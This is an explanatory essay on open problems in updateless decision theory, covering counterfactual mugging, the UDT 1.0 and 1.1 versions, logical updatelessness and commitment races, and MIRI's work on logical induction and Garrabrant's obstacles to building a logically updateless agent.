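# Open problems in updateless decision theory after MIRI stopped funding the work

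## What updateless decision theory says

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned anything, even when that plan now costs it money. It competes with the textbook view that an agent should revise its beliefs based on what it has learned and then do whatever looks best. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed UDT in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Dai asked what source code a designer should give an AI that can read its own source code. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, paid for much of the work that followed until June 2024, when it closed its Agent Foundations team.

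### Priors, policies and expected value

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before taking some information into account. For example, before a fair coin lands, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to tails. If it then sees heads, it would ordinarily update, changing the probability of heads to 1 and tails to 0.

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability. A bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $4 = $3. (Decision theorists prefer to count in utility, a number for how much the agent cares about an outcome. If every dollar matters equally to the agent, dollars will do.)

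A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes after each possible observation. "Take the umbrella if the sky is grey and leave it if the sky is blue" is a policy, and so is "always take the umbrella". With two observations and two actions, there are four possible policies.

An updateful agent updates its probabilities on everything it has learned, then takes the action with the highest expected value under those probabilities. An updateless agent compares its options by their expected value under its original prior. The two often agree. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) points out that the updateful method works in any finite game where only chance and the agent make moves, provided the agent forgets nothing. The method fails once the world also contains something that responds to what the agent *would* do in a situation, whether or not that situation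 ever arises. AlephNeil called such things "telepathic robots". A bank that lends only to people it judges likely to repay is a mild real-life analogue.

An updateless agent still responds to evidence, despite its name. Dai's 2009 post gives the example of an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, an AI must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a better score the more probability it gave to the colour that comes out. Suppose it never revises a belief, and instead searches for the rule, or policy, from past draws to predictions that earns the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. The best rule is to state the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 if the first ball is red. A conventional Bayesian would give the same numbers. The updateless agent responds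 to evidence in the usual way because it uses its observations to look up what its policy prescribes.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard case in which the two kinds of agent part company comes from Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people perfectly and never lies, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega works out what the agent would have done on heads, and pays the agent $1,000 if it would have handed over the $100 and nothing if it would have refused. The agent knows these rules. (Authors vary the sums, and also which side of the coin costs money. Nesov set $100 against $10,000.)

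Before the toss, a policy of paying when asked has an expected value of

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $1,000 = $450

and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. So committing to pay is worth $450 in advance. Nesov noted that an agent with fair warning could arrange this by contract, promising a third party a large forfeit if it ever refused Omega. But in the problem as Nesov posed it there is no warning. The agent first hears of the game when the coin has already landed heads.

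At that point, an updateful agent assigns heads a probability of 1, so the $1,000 drops out of the calculation. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so it refuses. Omega can foresee this, so the agent would have received nothing on tails either. An updateless agent still assigns heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each. It calculates an expected value of $450 for paying, so it pays.

Both agents calculate correctly, but they disagree about which probabilities should govern the choice, and that is much harder to settle than an arithmetical mistake. Refusing is intuitively appealing because the coin has already landed, paying gains the agent nothing, and there will be no more tosses. Nesov ruled out other reasons to pay by stipulating that Omega will not return and that the coin lands the same way in practically every parallel universe, so no counterpart elsewhere collects the prize.

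The case for paying rests on consistency over time. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) informally describes UDT as choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to if it had considered that it might end up in this situation. An updateful agent would gladly sign Nesov's contract on Monday to stop itself from doing what it will want to do on Tuesday. This inconsistency is more serious for an AI that can edit its own code than for people. Diffractor (2024) concludes in *UDT1.01* that if an AI will predictably rewrite its decision procedure as soon as it can, the work that went into the original procedure was wasted.

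Updateless decision theory sometimes recommends refusing to pay. Diffractor also works through a blackmail case in which a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. Omega sends a letter if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the owner will respond by sending Omega $100. Paying is the worse policy because it doesn't change the chance of termites, though it looks worthwhile once the letter arrives, since a letter followed by a payment implies a house without termites. Owners who would pay get the letter 99% of the time and lose $199 on average, counting the termites. Owners who would refuse get it only when they have termites, and lose $100 on average.

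A commenter named Caspian raised an objection to the mugging argument beneath Nesov's post. Suppose there is a second being, No-mega, who gives the prize only to agents who would have *refused* Omega. Let q be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − q the probability of meeting Omega. With a $1,000 prize in both cases, a policy of paying Omega is worth $450 × (1 − q), and a policy of refusing is worth $1,000 × q. Paying is better only if q is below 9/29, or about 31%. An updateless agent may not ignore No-mega on the grounds that Omega is the one who turned up, because, as another commenter saw, that would be updating on Omega's arrival. UDT's recommendation therefore depends on the prior probability of meeting each being. This is easy to miss because the problem usually starts with an agent that already knows it is in Omega's game.

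### Why there are two versions

Dai's first version, now UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time. On seeing observation o, the agent picks the action a that maximises

E_p(u | π*(o) = a)

Here p is the prior, u is utility, E_p is expected value under that prior, and π* is the agent's own policy. The vertical bar means "supposing that". The agent supposes that its policy answers o with a, but not that o has happened, which is what makes the theory updateless. In the mugging, o is "heads, and Omega is asking for $100". If the agent supposes that its policy answers o by paying, the expected value is $450, because that supposition also determines what Omega will predict if the coin lands tails.

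Dai first described the idea in terms of programs. The world is a program, or a collection of candidate programs, that runs the agent's code as a subroutine, and the agent considers how those programs would turn out for each output its code might return. This requires probabilities for mathematical facts the agent has not computed (logical uncertainty), and Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplied them. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) formalizes this description and represents the intuition as a function that takes an input, an output and a set of possible program histories and returns a probability. The formalism doesn't include a way to compute this function.

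The trouble with UDT 1.0 is that the agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues show this with an example in which an experimenter asks an agent to press a red or green button, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second request, and has it press again. The agent remembers the payoffs throughout. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each, so it should clearly press green both times.

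Now let the agent on its second press give probability p to its other self having pressed green (this p is an ordinary number, not the prior in the formula), and suppose its own choice does not shift that estimate. Then green is worth $10 × p and red is worth $5 × (1 − p). Red comes out ahead whenever

10p < 5(1 − p), that is, whenever p < 1/3

So an agent that starts out pessimistic about itself presses red, and if it reasons the same way on the first press, it gets $5. If the agent weren't told that this was the second press, it would observe the same thing both times, so a single choice would determine both presses and UDT 1.0 would press green.

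Dai had found this fault in 2010, using an example that doesn't involve pessimism. Omega copies an agent, labels the copies 1 and 2, and pays each of them $10 if one chooses option A and the other chooses option B. If the agent believes that the copies choose alike, it expects nothing from either option. If it believes that they choose differently, it expects $10 from either option and has to break the tie somehow. The other copy breaks the tie in the same way, so both choose A, for example, and get nothing.

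Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, optimises the whole policy at once. The agent picks the policy π that maximises

E_p(u | π* = π)

and then looks up what that policy prescribes for the observation in front of it. With the buttons there are four policies to compare: green twice is worth $10, red twice $5, and the two mixtures nothing. The agent's opinion of its other self no longer enters into it, because the policy covers both presses. For the copies, UDT 1.1 settles on "A if labelled 1, B if labelled 2" (or the reverse, provided both copies break that tie in the same way), and both get paid.

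Diffractor explains the difference between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 by treating the agent in each possible situation as a separate player, with all the players wanting the same thing. This game can still have bad equilibria, such as pressing red twice, where no single player can improve the outcome by changing its own move. UDT 1.0 can end up in such an equilibrium, whereas UDT 1.1 chooses for all the players together.

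UDT 1.1 requires an impractical amount of computation. In Diffractor's model, a policy specifies an action after every history shorter than n observations. With only two possible observations, two possible actions and n = 10, there are 1,023 such histories and 2 to the power of 1,023 policies, a number with 308 digits. UDT 1.1 is best read as a definition of the right answer. Partly because of the computation required, researchers who hoped to build something have kept returning to the version that chooses one action at a time.

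### What Dai still counted as unsolved

By 2023 Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory. That September, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai listed seven problems that the updateless approach had uncovered. Dai wrote that no one had definitively solved any of them, and was unsure whether UDT was even on the right track. Six of the problems are roughly as follows.

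- People seem to care especially about themselves and about the present moment, but UDT's utility function has no place for values that refer to "I" or "now", and it is unclear what people who hold such values should do.
- There are rival ways to reason from the fact of one's own existence (anthropic reasoning), and UDT treats them as differences in what agents care about, which leaves open whether that is right and where those preferences would come from.
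- In a population made up mostly of UDT-like agents, a few agents who follow causal decision theory, which counts only what an action itself brings about, can do better than the majority by defecting against partners who cooperate in the belief that they are probably facing their own kind.
- Game theory among UDT agents is generally more confusing than anything that causal decision theorists have to deal with.
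- UDT assumes an agent that has its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, and humans have neither, so it is hard to see how they should reason about the ways their choices correlate with other people's.
- Nobody has a settled definition of "if my algorithm returned this output" for an algorithm that in fact returns another, or an assurance that the candidate definitions lead to sensible decisions.

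The puzzles about populations and game theory bear on how updateless agents would treat one another, and the one about definitions affects every version of the theory. The entry that affects UDT itself most deeply combines two problems, logical updatelessness and commitment races. An agent learns by thinking as well as by observing the world, and logical updatelessness would extend the refusal to update to the results of computations. A commitment race is a situation in which each agent gains by binding itself before it has learned or thought about what the others will do. Dai worried that such races extend into "logical time", roughly the order in which agents work things out, regardless of clock time.

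In the comments to *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), the LessWrong writer cousin_it posted a list of open problems that includes a game for two players. Each player writes down a sum of money. If the sums total more than $10, both get nothing, and otherwise each gets what they wrote. Two superintelligences could presumably agree on $5 each. But a human facing a superintelligence can write $9, confident that it will predict this and write $1, so the superintelligence's ability to predict the human puts it at a disadvantage.

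Nesov saw nothing to explain here, because the problem stipulates that one player is a rock with "$9" written on it, and the best response to such a rock is $1. Dai replied in the same thread thirteen years later that the weak human player is not a rock, because it chooses its demand by reasoning about the opponent. The human expects the opponent to simulate it, update on the result and play the best response to whatever it writes, so it writes $9. That reasoning works only against a player who updates on what it computes. If the opponent held to a policy of demanding $5 regardless, the human would have no reason to demand $9. But if both players commit to a demand before thinking about each other, and both choose $9, they both get nothing. Dai called "be logically updateless" the seemingly obvious lesson of the game, and added that how to do it without causing other problems is also an open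 problem.

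## Whether an agent should be updateless about mathematics

Dai's advice to "be logically updateless" concerns facts such as whether the trillionth decimal digit of pi is even or odd. The definition of pi determines the answer, and a short program would find it if it ran for long enough. Someone who hasn't run the program doesn't know the answer, and should treat a bet on it like a bet on a fair coin. Such a person has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what they already know but that they haven't computed.

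Standard probability theory has no room for this. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the digit is in fact odd. The axioms of arithmetic and the definition of pi then imply that it is odd, so an agent that is certain of the axioms must give "the digit is odd" a probability of 1. Two commenters argued about this beneath *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a LessWrong post. One held that nobody can consistently be certain of the axioms and give a digit of pi a 50% chance of being odd. The other replied that 50% is consistent with what a person knows before doing the calculation. That seems sensible, but it abandons the usual rules, which describe a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion from its premises. (MIRI researchers later devised logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical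 sentences and improve them with time, to supply better rules.)

### The mugging with a digit instead of a coin

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaced the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Omega computes, say, the trillionth digit. If it is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid had the digit been even, and if so gives the agent $1,000.

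An agent that hasn't computed the digit gives each answer a probability of 1/2, so a policy of paying is worth $450, as it was with the coin. Once the agent computes that the digit is even and updates on this, it refuses to pay. So the agent is inconsistent over time, as it was with the coin. Before doing the calculation, it would gladly sign a contract to pay, but afterwards it would want to get out of it.

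One of Nesov's commenters worried that Omega could pick a digit it already knew to be even, and so collect $100 from every agent willing to pay. Nesov stipulated that Omega isn't trying to win and would run the game either way. Other safeguards don't require trusting Omega's motives. The agent could name a random number before hearing about the game, and Omega could use the digit in that position. Or Omega could toss a coin to decide whether "even" or "odd" costs the agent money. But these safeguards put ordinary chance back into the problem, and the difficult case is a fixed digit that the agent simply doesn't know. Nesov noted that picking the position at random is a perfect analogue of tossing a coin.

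### What Omega is supposed to calculate

A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, and Omega can simply run the agent's code on the input "the coin landed heads" to find out what the agent would have done. But if the trillionth digit is odd, it could never have been even. A commenter beneath *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asked what an agent that checks the digit for itself would have done if the digit had been even and it had verified this. The question has no answer, because checking would have shown the agent that the digit is odd. Omega could lie about the digit and watch what the agent does, but that only works on an agent that doesn't check.

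Formal logic is no help, because everything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). If the digit is odd, assuming that it is even lets one prove both that the agent would have paid and that it would have refused. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by the MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein, shows how this can make a decision procedure fail. The procedure searches for proofs of statements like "if the agent takes this action, it gets this outcome", starting with the best outcome, and recommends the first action for which it finds a proof.

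A procedure that evaluates actions by proving their payoffs can go wrong on an agent whose code always returns Low, in a world where High would bring 3, Med 2 and Low 1. Because the code provably never returns Med, and an if-then statement with a false first half counts as true, the procedure can prove "if the agent takes Med, it gets 3". If it looks at Med before High, it recommends Med. The procedure avoids this error when it analyses its own choice, but in counterfactual mugging Omega has to analyse another agent's.

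People do reason about impossible cases, though, and often seem to get them right. Soares and Fallenstein give the example that the cryptography protecting the internet would fail if P equalled NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve). This sounds true, and would still sound true if somebody proved that P and NP differ. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no formal method for judging such claims that would suit a decision theory, and weren't sure that a satisfactory general method exists.

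Nesov's own proposal was for Omega to edit the agent's code. Omega replaces the procedure that tests whether the digit is even with the answer "even", then runs the result. The edited program is different from the original, but it contains no contradiction. Dai pointed out in the comments that an agent facing this kind of Omega has a reason to pay even if it thinks that mathematics could not have been otherwise. When its test returns "even", the digit may be even, or the agent may be the edited copy and the digit odd. The agent can't tell which, so it should act as if it doesn't know. On this reading, the agent's uncertainty is about its own source code.

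But surgery works only if the agent's knowledge of the digit is stored in one place. A commenter asked how Omega would handle a version of the game about whether 0 is odd or 1 is even, since facts like these affect almost everything a mind does. Nesov agreed that this surgery would be hard and far from obvious, but saw it as the same operation on a larger scale. The commenter concluded that "what would you do if 1 were even?" has no objective answer, because the answer depends on Omega's code. An agent that knew the code could then rewrite itself to get the prize, and any decision procedure could be given a reason to rewrite itself. *Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) similarly objects that this kind of mugging rewards an agent's "ritual of cognition" rather than its actions. Its example is a reasoner that computes the digit by an obscure route that Omega's surgery misses.

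Another suggestion, from the comments on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, is to compare the lengths of proofs. Suppose the digit is odd. There may be a short proof, from the agent's code, of "if the digit is even, the agent pays". The only proof of "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" may have to calculate the digit and then use the contradiction between that result and the assumption that the digit is even. Omega should use the shorter proof and give the agent its prize.

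Someone objected that the digit might have a very short proof, in which case the agent could lose the prize through no fault of its decision-making. The reply was that such a fact is a poor substitute for a coin flip. If the game depended on whether 1 equals 1, every agent would have known the answer in advance, and none would have wanted to commit to paying. This reply seems right, and it means that an agent needs logical updatelessness only for results it was once in real doubt about.

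That limit is hard to apply because a bounded agent can't write down what it already knew. For a coin, "before the toss" identifies a definite state of information, but there is no comparable moment before mathematics. The agent has to do some reasoning just to understand Omega's rules and see that $1,000 is more than $100. If it disregarded every result it had ever computed, it would no longer understand the game, and its choice might as well be random. If it disregards too little, it already knows the digit and refuses to pay. It has to disregard some results and keep others, and nothing in the problem determines which.

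### The argument for logical updatelessness

Despite these difficulties, the case for extending updatelessness to mathematics is a serious one. It has five steps.

1. An agent can bet on a digit it hasn't computed. It gives "even" and "odd" a probability of 1/2 each, and accepts or declines bets accordingly.
2. The result of a computation plays the same role as an observation. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* imagined a safe whose combination anyone can work out by solving a certain mathematical problem. Not knowing what is in the safe is ordinary ignorance about the world, and not knowing the solution is logical uncertainty, but here they amount to the same thing.
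3. Updating on the result changes which worlds the agent cares about. Beforehand, $1,000 in the case where the digit is odd counted for $500 in its plans. Afterwards it counts for nothing, though the agent likes money as much as ever.
4. So, before it computes the digit, the agent would want to bind itself to pay.
5. A designer who can foresee this should build an agent that doesn't need binding.

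*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* concludes that if an AI handles logical uncertainty well enough to bet on digits of pi, consistency seems to require it to keep an unchanging "logical prior". The AI would have to go on paying Omega even when the answer had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The post asks whether there is any way to avoid this uncomfortable conclusion.

Dai devised a case in which an agent has an especially strong wish to bind itself. The millionth digit of pi decides which of two AIs, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples, gets to choose the future of the universe. The AI with the choice can have 10 billion of its own favourite objects, or give the other AI 10 billion times as many of that AI's favourites. Suppose both AIs follow the same policy. Before anyone has computed the digit, the paperclip AI would choose a policy of giving,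 because it offers a 1/2 chance of the enormous number of paperclips, while a policy of keeping offers a 1/2 chance of the small number. But once the paperclip AI knows that the digit gives it the choice, giving brings it no paperclips.

One commenter agreed that the AI should give, but thought logical uncertainty was irrelevant. Presumably there are many parallel universes where AIs play games like this one, and the roles are reversed in about half of them, so paperclip AIs gain when staple AIs give in those universes. This explanation fails if the problem stipulates that there are no other universes.

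A logically updateless agent can still calculate. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto 2024) sometimes describes updateless agents as if they were scared of information, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected in the comments. He wrote that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, because learning just means reacting to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, adding that the agent uses its prior to decide whether a future action should depend on a future piece of information. For example, an agent that expects a quiz host to ask for the trillionth digit of pi can plan to compute the digit and answer correctly, and also plan to pay Omega regardless of what the digit is.

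There is a technical objection to the second step of the argument, that a computed result plays the same role as an observation. In ordinary UDT the agent has a fixed collection of possible worlds, and it learns from observations only where in the collection it is. Another comment beneath *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that a mathematical result is different because it gives the agent information about the collection itself. Seeing heads leaves the value of every policy unchanged, since the agent had already allowed for both outcomes of the coin flip. Computing the digit can change the value of every policy, which leaves the agent with an old valuation and a new one, and UDT has no rule for combining them. The commenter didn't know how to solve this and leaned towards not paying.

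Another doubt is whether what the designer wants determines what the agent should do. A designer who doesn't know the digit has good reason to build an AI with a fixed logical prior, because the bet has an expected value of $450. One participant in that discussion thought this was very likely the right answer to "what kind of AI should I write?", but that Dai was asking a much harder question, "what decision theory should I be following?" Someone who has already calculated the digit can no longer commit to paying before knowing it. An argument that this person should pay has to show that the preferences of a more ignorant self should still guide them. The expected value of $450 can't show that, because it is calculated from the ignorant self's probabilities.

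### Updating on computations but not on observations

A commenter on Soto's post proposed a compromise in which the agent is updateless about observations but updates on computations. This agent would pay Omega in the coin version, because it saw the coin land heads, but refuse in the digit version, because it calculated that the digit was even.

The commenter gave two reasons. An agent that updates on its computations never has an incentive not to think clearly, so commitment races, in which agents hurry to bind themselves before thinking about each other, would come to a reasonable end. And the agent could still cooperate in the Newcomblike problems that are common in real life. (A Newcomblike problem is one where somebody's behaviour depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, as when a lender predicts who will repay.)

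The commenter saw the appeal of treating the two kinds of uncertainty alike, but was "so horrified by the mess" of being updateless about logic that updating on it looked good. An agent that updates on logic would lose some money in logical muggings, but the commenter found it hard to see why these would be common. If they did come up, the agent could make an explicit commitment, such as building another agent that was bound to pay.

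Soto's first reply was that there is no sharp line between computational facts and empirical ones. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that no statement is true purely by virtue of its meaning and immune to evidence. He held that we test our beliefs against experience together, not one by one, and that we could in principle revise even logic and mathematics to fit what we observe. If Quine is right, a rule that treats mathematical facts differently from observed ones has no firm basis. Soto wasn't sure that this philosophical problem is also a practical one, and was willing to assume that all the superintelligences that matter would classify facts the same way.

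The commenter saw no fuzziness in the distinction between observation and calculation. Given a prior over universes and a channel through which observations arrive, one can define an agent that is updateless about whatever comes through the channel but updates on its own calculations. A third participant distinguished the two by considering an agent with unlimited computing power, which would still learn something from observing the world but would have nothing left to learn from calculating.

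The commenter's definition seems to answer Quine, since it classifies facts by how they reach the agent, whatever kind of facts they are. But it makes the agent's behaviour depend on things that hardly seem to matter. An agent that reads in a published table that the trillionth digit is even has made an observation, so it pays, but if it then checks the table by calculating the digit itself, it refuses. An agent that runs its calculation on a rented computer might pay or refuse, depending on whether the computer counts as part of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein mention agents spread across several machines as a case where the boundary between agent and environment begins to blur. These cases don't make the compromise incoherent, but it is hard to believe that the decision to pay $100 should depend on who owns the computer.

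Soto also doubted that explicit commitments could make up the loss. The agent has to choose its commitments before it has thought much, so it may choose badly. It could try to ignore only the results that would hurt it. But if the procedure for picking out those results depends on what they are, they have already influenced the agent, and anyone predicting its behaviour can exploit that. Otherwise, the agent is simply being updateless. An agent that knew exactly which games it would face could plan for each one, as with the quiz host, but usually it knows neither the games nor which calculations will matter.

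The commenter replied that commitments were never meant as a full solution, and accepted that an agent that updates on computations will lose some value and fail some of the tests that theorists would like it to pass. This position is consistent, but it gives up one of the main attractions of updateless theories. In the same thread, Dai suggested calling a decision theory self-endorsing if an agent that could switch to any other theory would keep the one it has. An agent that updates on computations fails this test whenever it hears about the digit game before working out the digit, because it would then want to become an agent that pays.

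Soto's remaining worry was about other agents. Soto would forgo the advantages of being updateless about logic if he were very sure that everyone else would too and had reliable ways to deter exploitation. All superintelligences could conceivably settle on this arrangement, but Soto did not think it very probable, since they may start with quite different priors and make commitments early. Telling them all to use the correct decision theory to find the best arrangement would not help, because they may disagree about which theory is correct. Even so, Soto thought it highly probable that almost all deliberation is mostly safe in practice.

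The commenter didn't see why it would matter if some agents were updateless about logic, and asked for a realistic bargaining case where this *helps*. The bargaining discussion in Soto's post seemed to show logical updatelessness leading to terrible decisions. Soto was short of time, offered to continue in person, and didn't give an example in the thread.

The $10 game partly answers it, since a player who would demand $5 whatever the opponent writes gives the opponent no reason to write $9. But that player gets nothing if the opponent writes $9 anyway.

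A better case may come from an example that Soares and Fallenstein use for another purpose. An AI is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its programmers, who predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. Each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one side defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the programmers cooperate exactly when they predict that the AI will. An AI that cooperates then expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8, and one that defects expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

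Suppose the AI can work out the programmers' move by simulating them before it chooses. If it updates on the result, it defects, because defecting has a higher payoff against either move. The programmers usually foresee this, so the AI's expected payoff is 1.2, and it would have been better off not running the simulation. That counts against the claim that updating on computations never discourages clear thinking. An AI that observed the programmers' move instead of computing it, and was updateless about observations, would have kept cooperating and had an expected payoff of 1.8.

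## Attempts to build a logically updateless agent

An AI that keeps cooperating after simulating its programmers has to choose as if it had never run the simulation. This requires probabilities for all the results the simulation might have had. Dai's original proposal left these to an unspecified "mathematical intuition". In 2016 MIRI researchers found a method that could supply them, logical induction, and later attempts to build a logically updateless agent have started from it.

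### Logical induction

Unlike the probability that a fair coin will land heads, the probability a reasoner assigns to the result of a calculation can change when the reasoner thinks harder. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch et al., 2016) gives the example of a claim about an extremely distant digit of pi. A reasoner might start with 10% confidence in the claim and rightly move to nearly 0% or nearly 100% without observing anything new.

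Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day the market sets prices for a finite list of sentences, and the list grows over time. A theorem prover, called the deductive process, adds newly proved sentences to the known facts. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares according to the prices. Each must be efficient, meaning that its running time is at most polynomial in the number of days.

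A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader exploits a market if its profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. For example, suppose a market keeps charging 30 cents for a share that pays $1 if a particular distant digit of pi is odd, for one digit after another. About half the digits are odd, so a simple program can exploit the market by buying one share each time, gaining 20 cents per share on average.

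Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. The algorithm works through an infinite list of all possible traders, adding one to a pool each day. It then searches for prices at which the pool's combined trades can make at most a tiny profit, however the unproved sentences turn out. The algorithm is far too slow to be useful in practice. If the digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles at about 10 cents for distant digits. Prices also come to reflect patterns in mathematical facts long before anyone could check the individual cases, and in the limit they obey the ordinary laws of probability.

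Logical induction sets a weaker standard of rationality than the traditional one. The usual argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks them a set of bets that is certain to lose money, called a Dutch book. Demski and colleagues point out that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the customer. In mathematics it is hard to say what the customer knows, because some consequences of a belief take far longer to work out than others. Logical induction therefore requires only that nobody can easily find a Dutch book.

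These guarantees apply only in the long run. A trader with a bad strategy and a large starting budget can hold prices at absurd levels until it has lost its money, so early prices can be almost anything.

### Garrabrant's two obstacles

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) explains why the obvious way to make decisions with a logical inductor doesn't work. That method is to look up the expected utility of each action, supposing the agent takes it, and choose the action with the highest.

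One obstacle is that an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. In Garrabrant's example, an agent can take $5 or $10, and its utility is the money divided by 10, so $5 is worth 0.5 and $10 is worth 1. The agent takes the $5 only if the market's expected utility for doing so is higher. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that taking the $10 would bring a utility of about 0. The bet is conditional, so it is void if the agent doesn't take the $10. The market's expected utility is 0.5 for the $5 and about 0 for the $10, so the agent takes the $5. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day, and the agent goes on taking the $5 forever.

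A commenter suggested giving money to traders who bet that every action has some chance of happening. Sam Eisenstat, who worked with Garrabrant and Demski on these problems, replied that this wouldn't help, because the bad trader loses money only if the agent takes the $10. Eisenstat also noted that the agent gets this case right if the market is consistent in simple logic and gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved, because the agent can prove what $10 is worth. But the method was meant for problems where the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience.

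The standard remedy is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes an action it wouldn't otherwise choose. In Garrabrant's version, it takes any action whose market probability is below some small number ε. The agent then learns that $10 is better, and takes $5 at most a fraction ε of the time. Garrabrant saw two problems with this. Even an occasional terrible action could be disastrous for an agent that makes many decisions. The deeper problem is that an action taken to explore can have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately, especially when someone is predicting the agent.

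To show this, Garrabrant changed the payoffs to reward the agent for being predictable. Leaving out a scaling factor, its score is

A + 100 × P(A = 5)

where A is 5 or 10, depending on what the agent takes, and P(A = 5) is the market's probability that it will take the 5. An agent that reliably takes the 5 scores 105, and one that reliably takes the 10 scores 10. But the market can't foresee when the agent will explore, so P(A = 5) is the same whether the exploring agent takes the 5 or the 10. On the evidence of its experiments, taking the 10 always adds five points. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 and loses nearly all of the bonus. For the same reason, an exploring agent learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that is trying to imitate it. Its experimental defections go unpredicted and therefore pay off, and by the time the opponent has learned to expect them,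 the agent treats the opponent's move as independent of its own.

The other obstacle is the lack of any way to be updateless about computations. To isolate it, Garrabrant made the predictor so powerful that it can foresee even the agent's explorations, but hid one thing from it: a random bit b, equal to 0 or 1, that the agent knows. The score is now

A + b × 100 × Q(A = 5 | b = 0)

where Q is the predictor's probability. The bonus is available only when b is 1, but it depends on what the agent would have done if b had been 0. If the predictor is always right, the four policies score as follows.

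| Policy | Score if b = 0 | Score if b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Always take 5 | 5 | 105 | 55 |
| Take 5 if b = 0, take 10 if b = 1 | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |
| Take 10 if b = 0, take 5 if b = 1 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |

An agent that updates on b takes the 10 nearly every time. When b is 0 there is no bonus to win, and when b is 1 the agent can no longer affect what it would have done in the other case. Garrabrant thought the problem comes up all the time, although it looks contrived. People who don't have a secret sometimes refuse to answer questions, even though refusing does them some social harm, so that a refusal won't give them away when they do have one. Poker players face the same problem whenever they decide how to play a weak hand.

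UDT solves this problem for a Bayesian, who can go back to the prior and choose a policy from there. In the prior, b is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Garrabrant saw no way to do the same with a logical inductor. A Bayesian's current beliefs are a prior plus a list of observations, and one can remove an observation from the list. A logical inductor's prices result from trading and aren't organised this way.

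### Universal inductors

Garrabrant had already tried to give the inductor a prior of this kind. *Universal Inductors* describes a logical inductor with no theorem prover. Its probabilities form a proper probability distribution over infinite strings of 0s and 1s on every day, not just in the limit. To get a logical inductor for arithmetic, one pairs each position in the string with a sentence, so that a 1 means the sentence is true, and then conditions on the theorems proved so far. Conditioning the same distribution on the theorems of set theory gives a logical inductor for set theory.

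This looked promising for UDT because learning a theorem had become an ordinary Bayesian update, which an agent could decline to make. In Garrabrant's design, one part of the agent proved theorems, and the other used the unconditioned distribution to choose a policy, which assigned an action to each list of theorems the first part might prove. The agent then took the action assigned to the list it had actually proved.

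The design fails because a universal inductor is uncertain about which theory it is dealing with but has hardly any uncertainty about the results of computations. A short program prints the digits of pi. A string that matches pi for a trillion places and then differs needs a longer program, so the universal inductor gives it a much lower probability. After seeing enough digits, a powerful universal inductor can predict later ones, even without being given any axioms of arithmetic. The agent therefore can't go back to a state in which the digit is equally likely to be odd or even.

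*Doubts about Updatelessness* works out what such an agent does when Omega offers $2 if a distant binary digit of pi has one value and asks for $1 if it has the other. If the digit has the winning value, the agent adopts a policy of paying when asked, because it is almost sure it will never be asked and so values the policy at about $2. If the digit has the losing value, the agent values the same policy at about −$1 and refuses. The post calls this the best outcome, since the agent collects real prizes and never actually pays.

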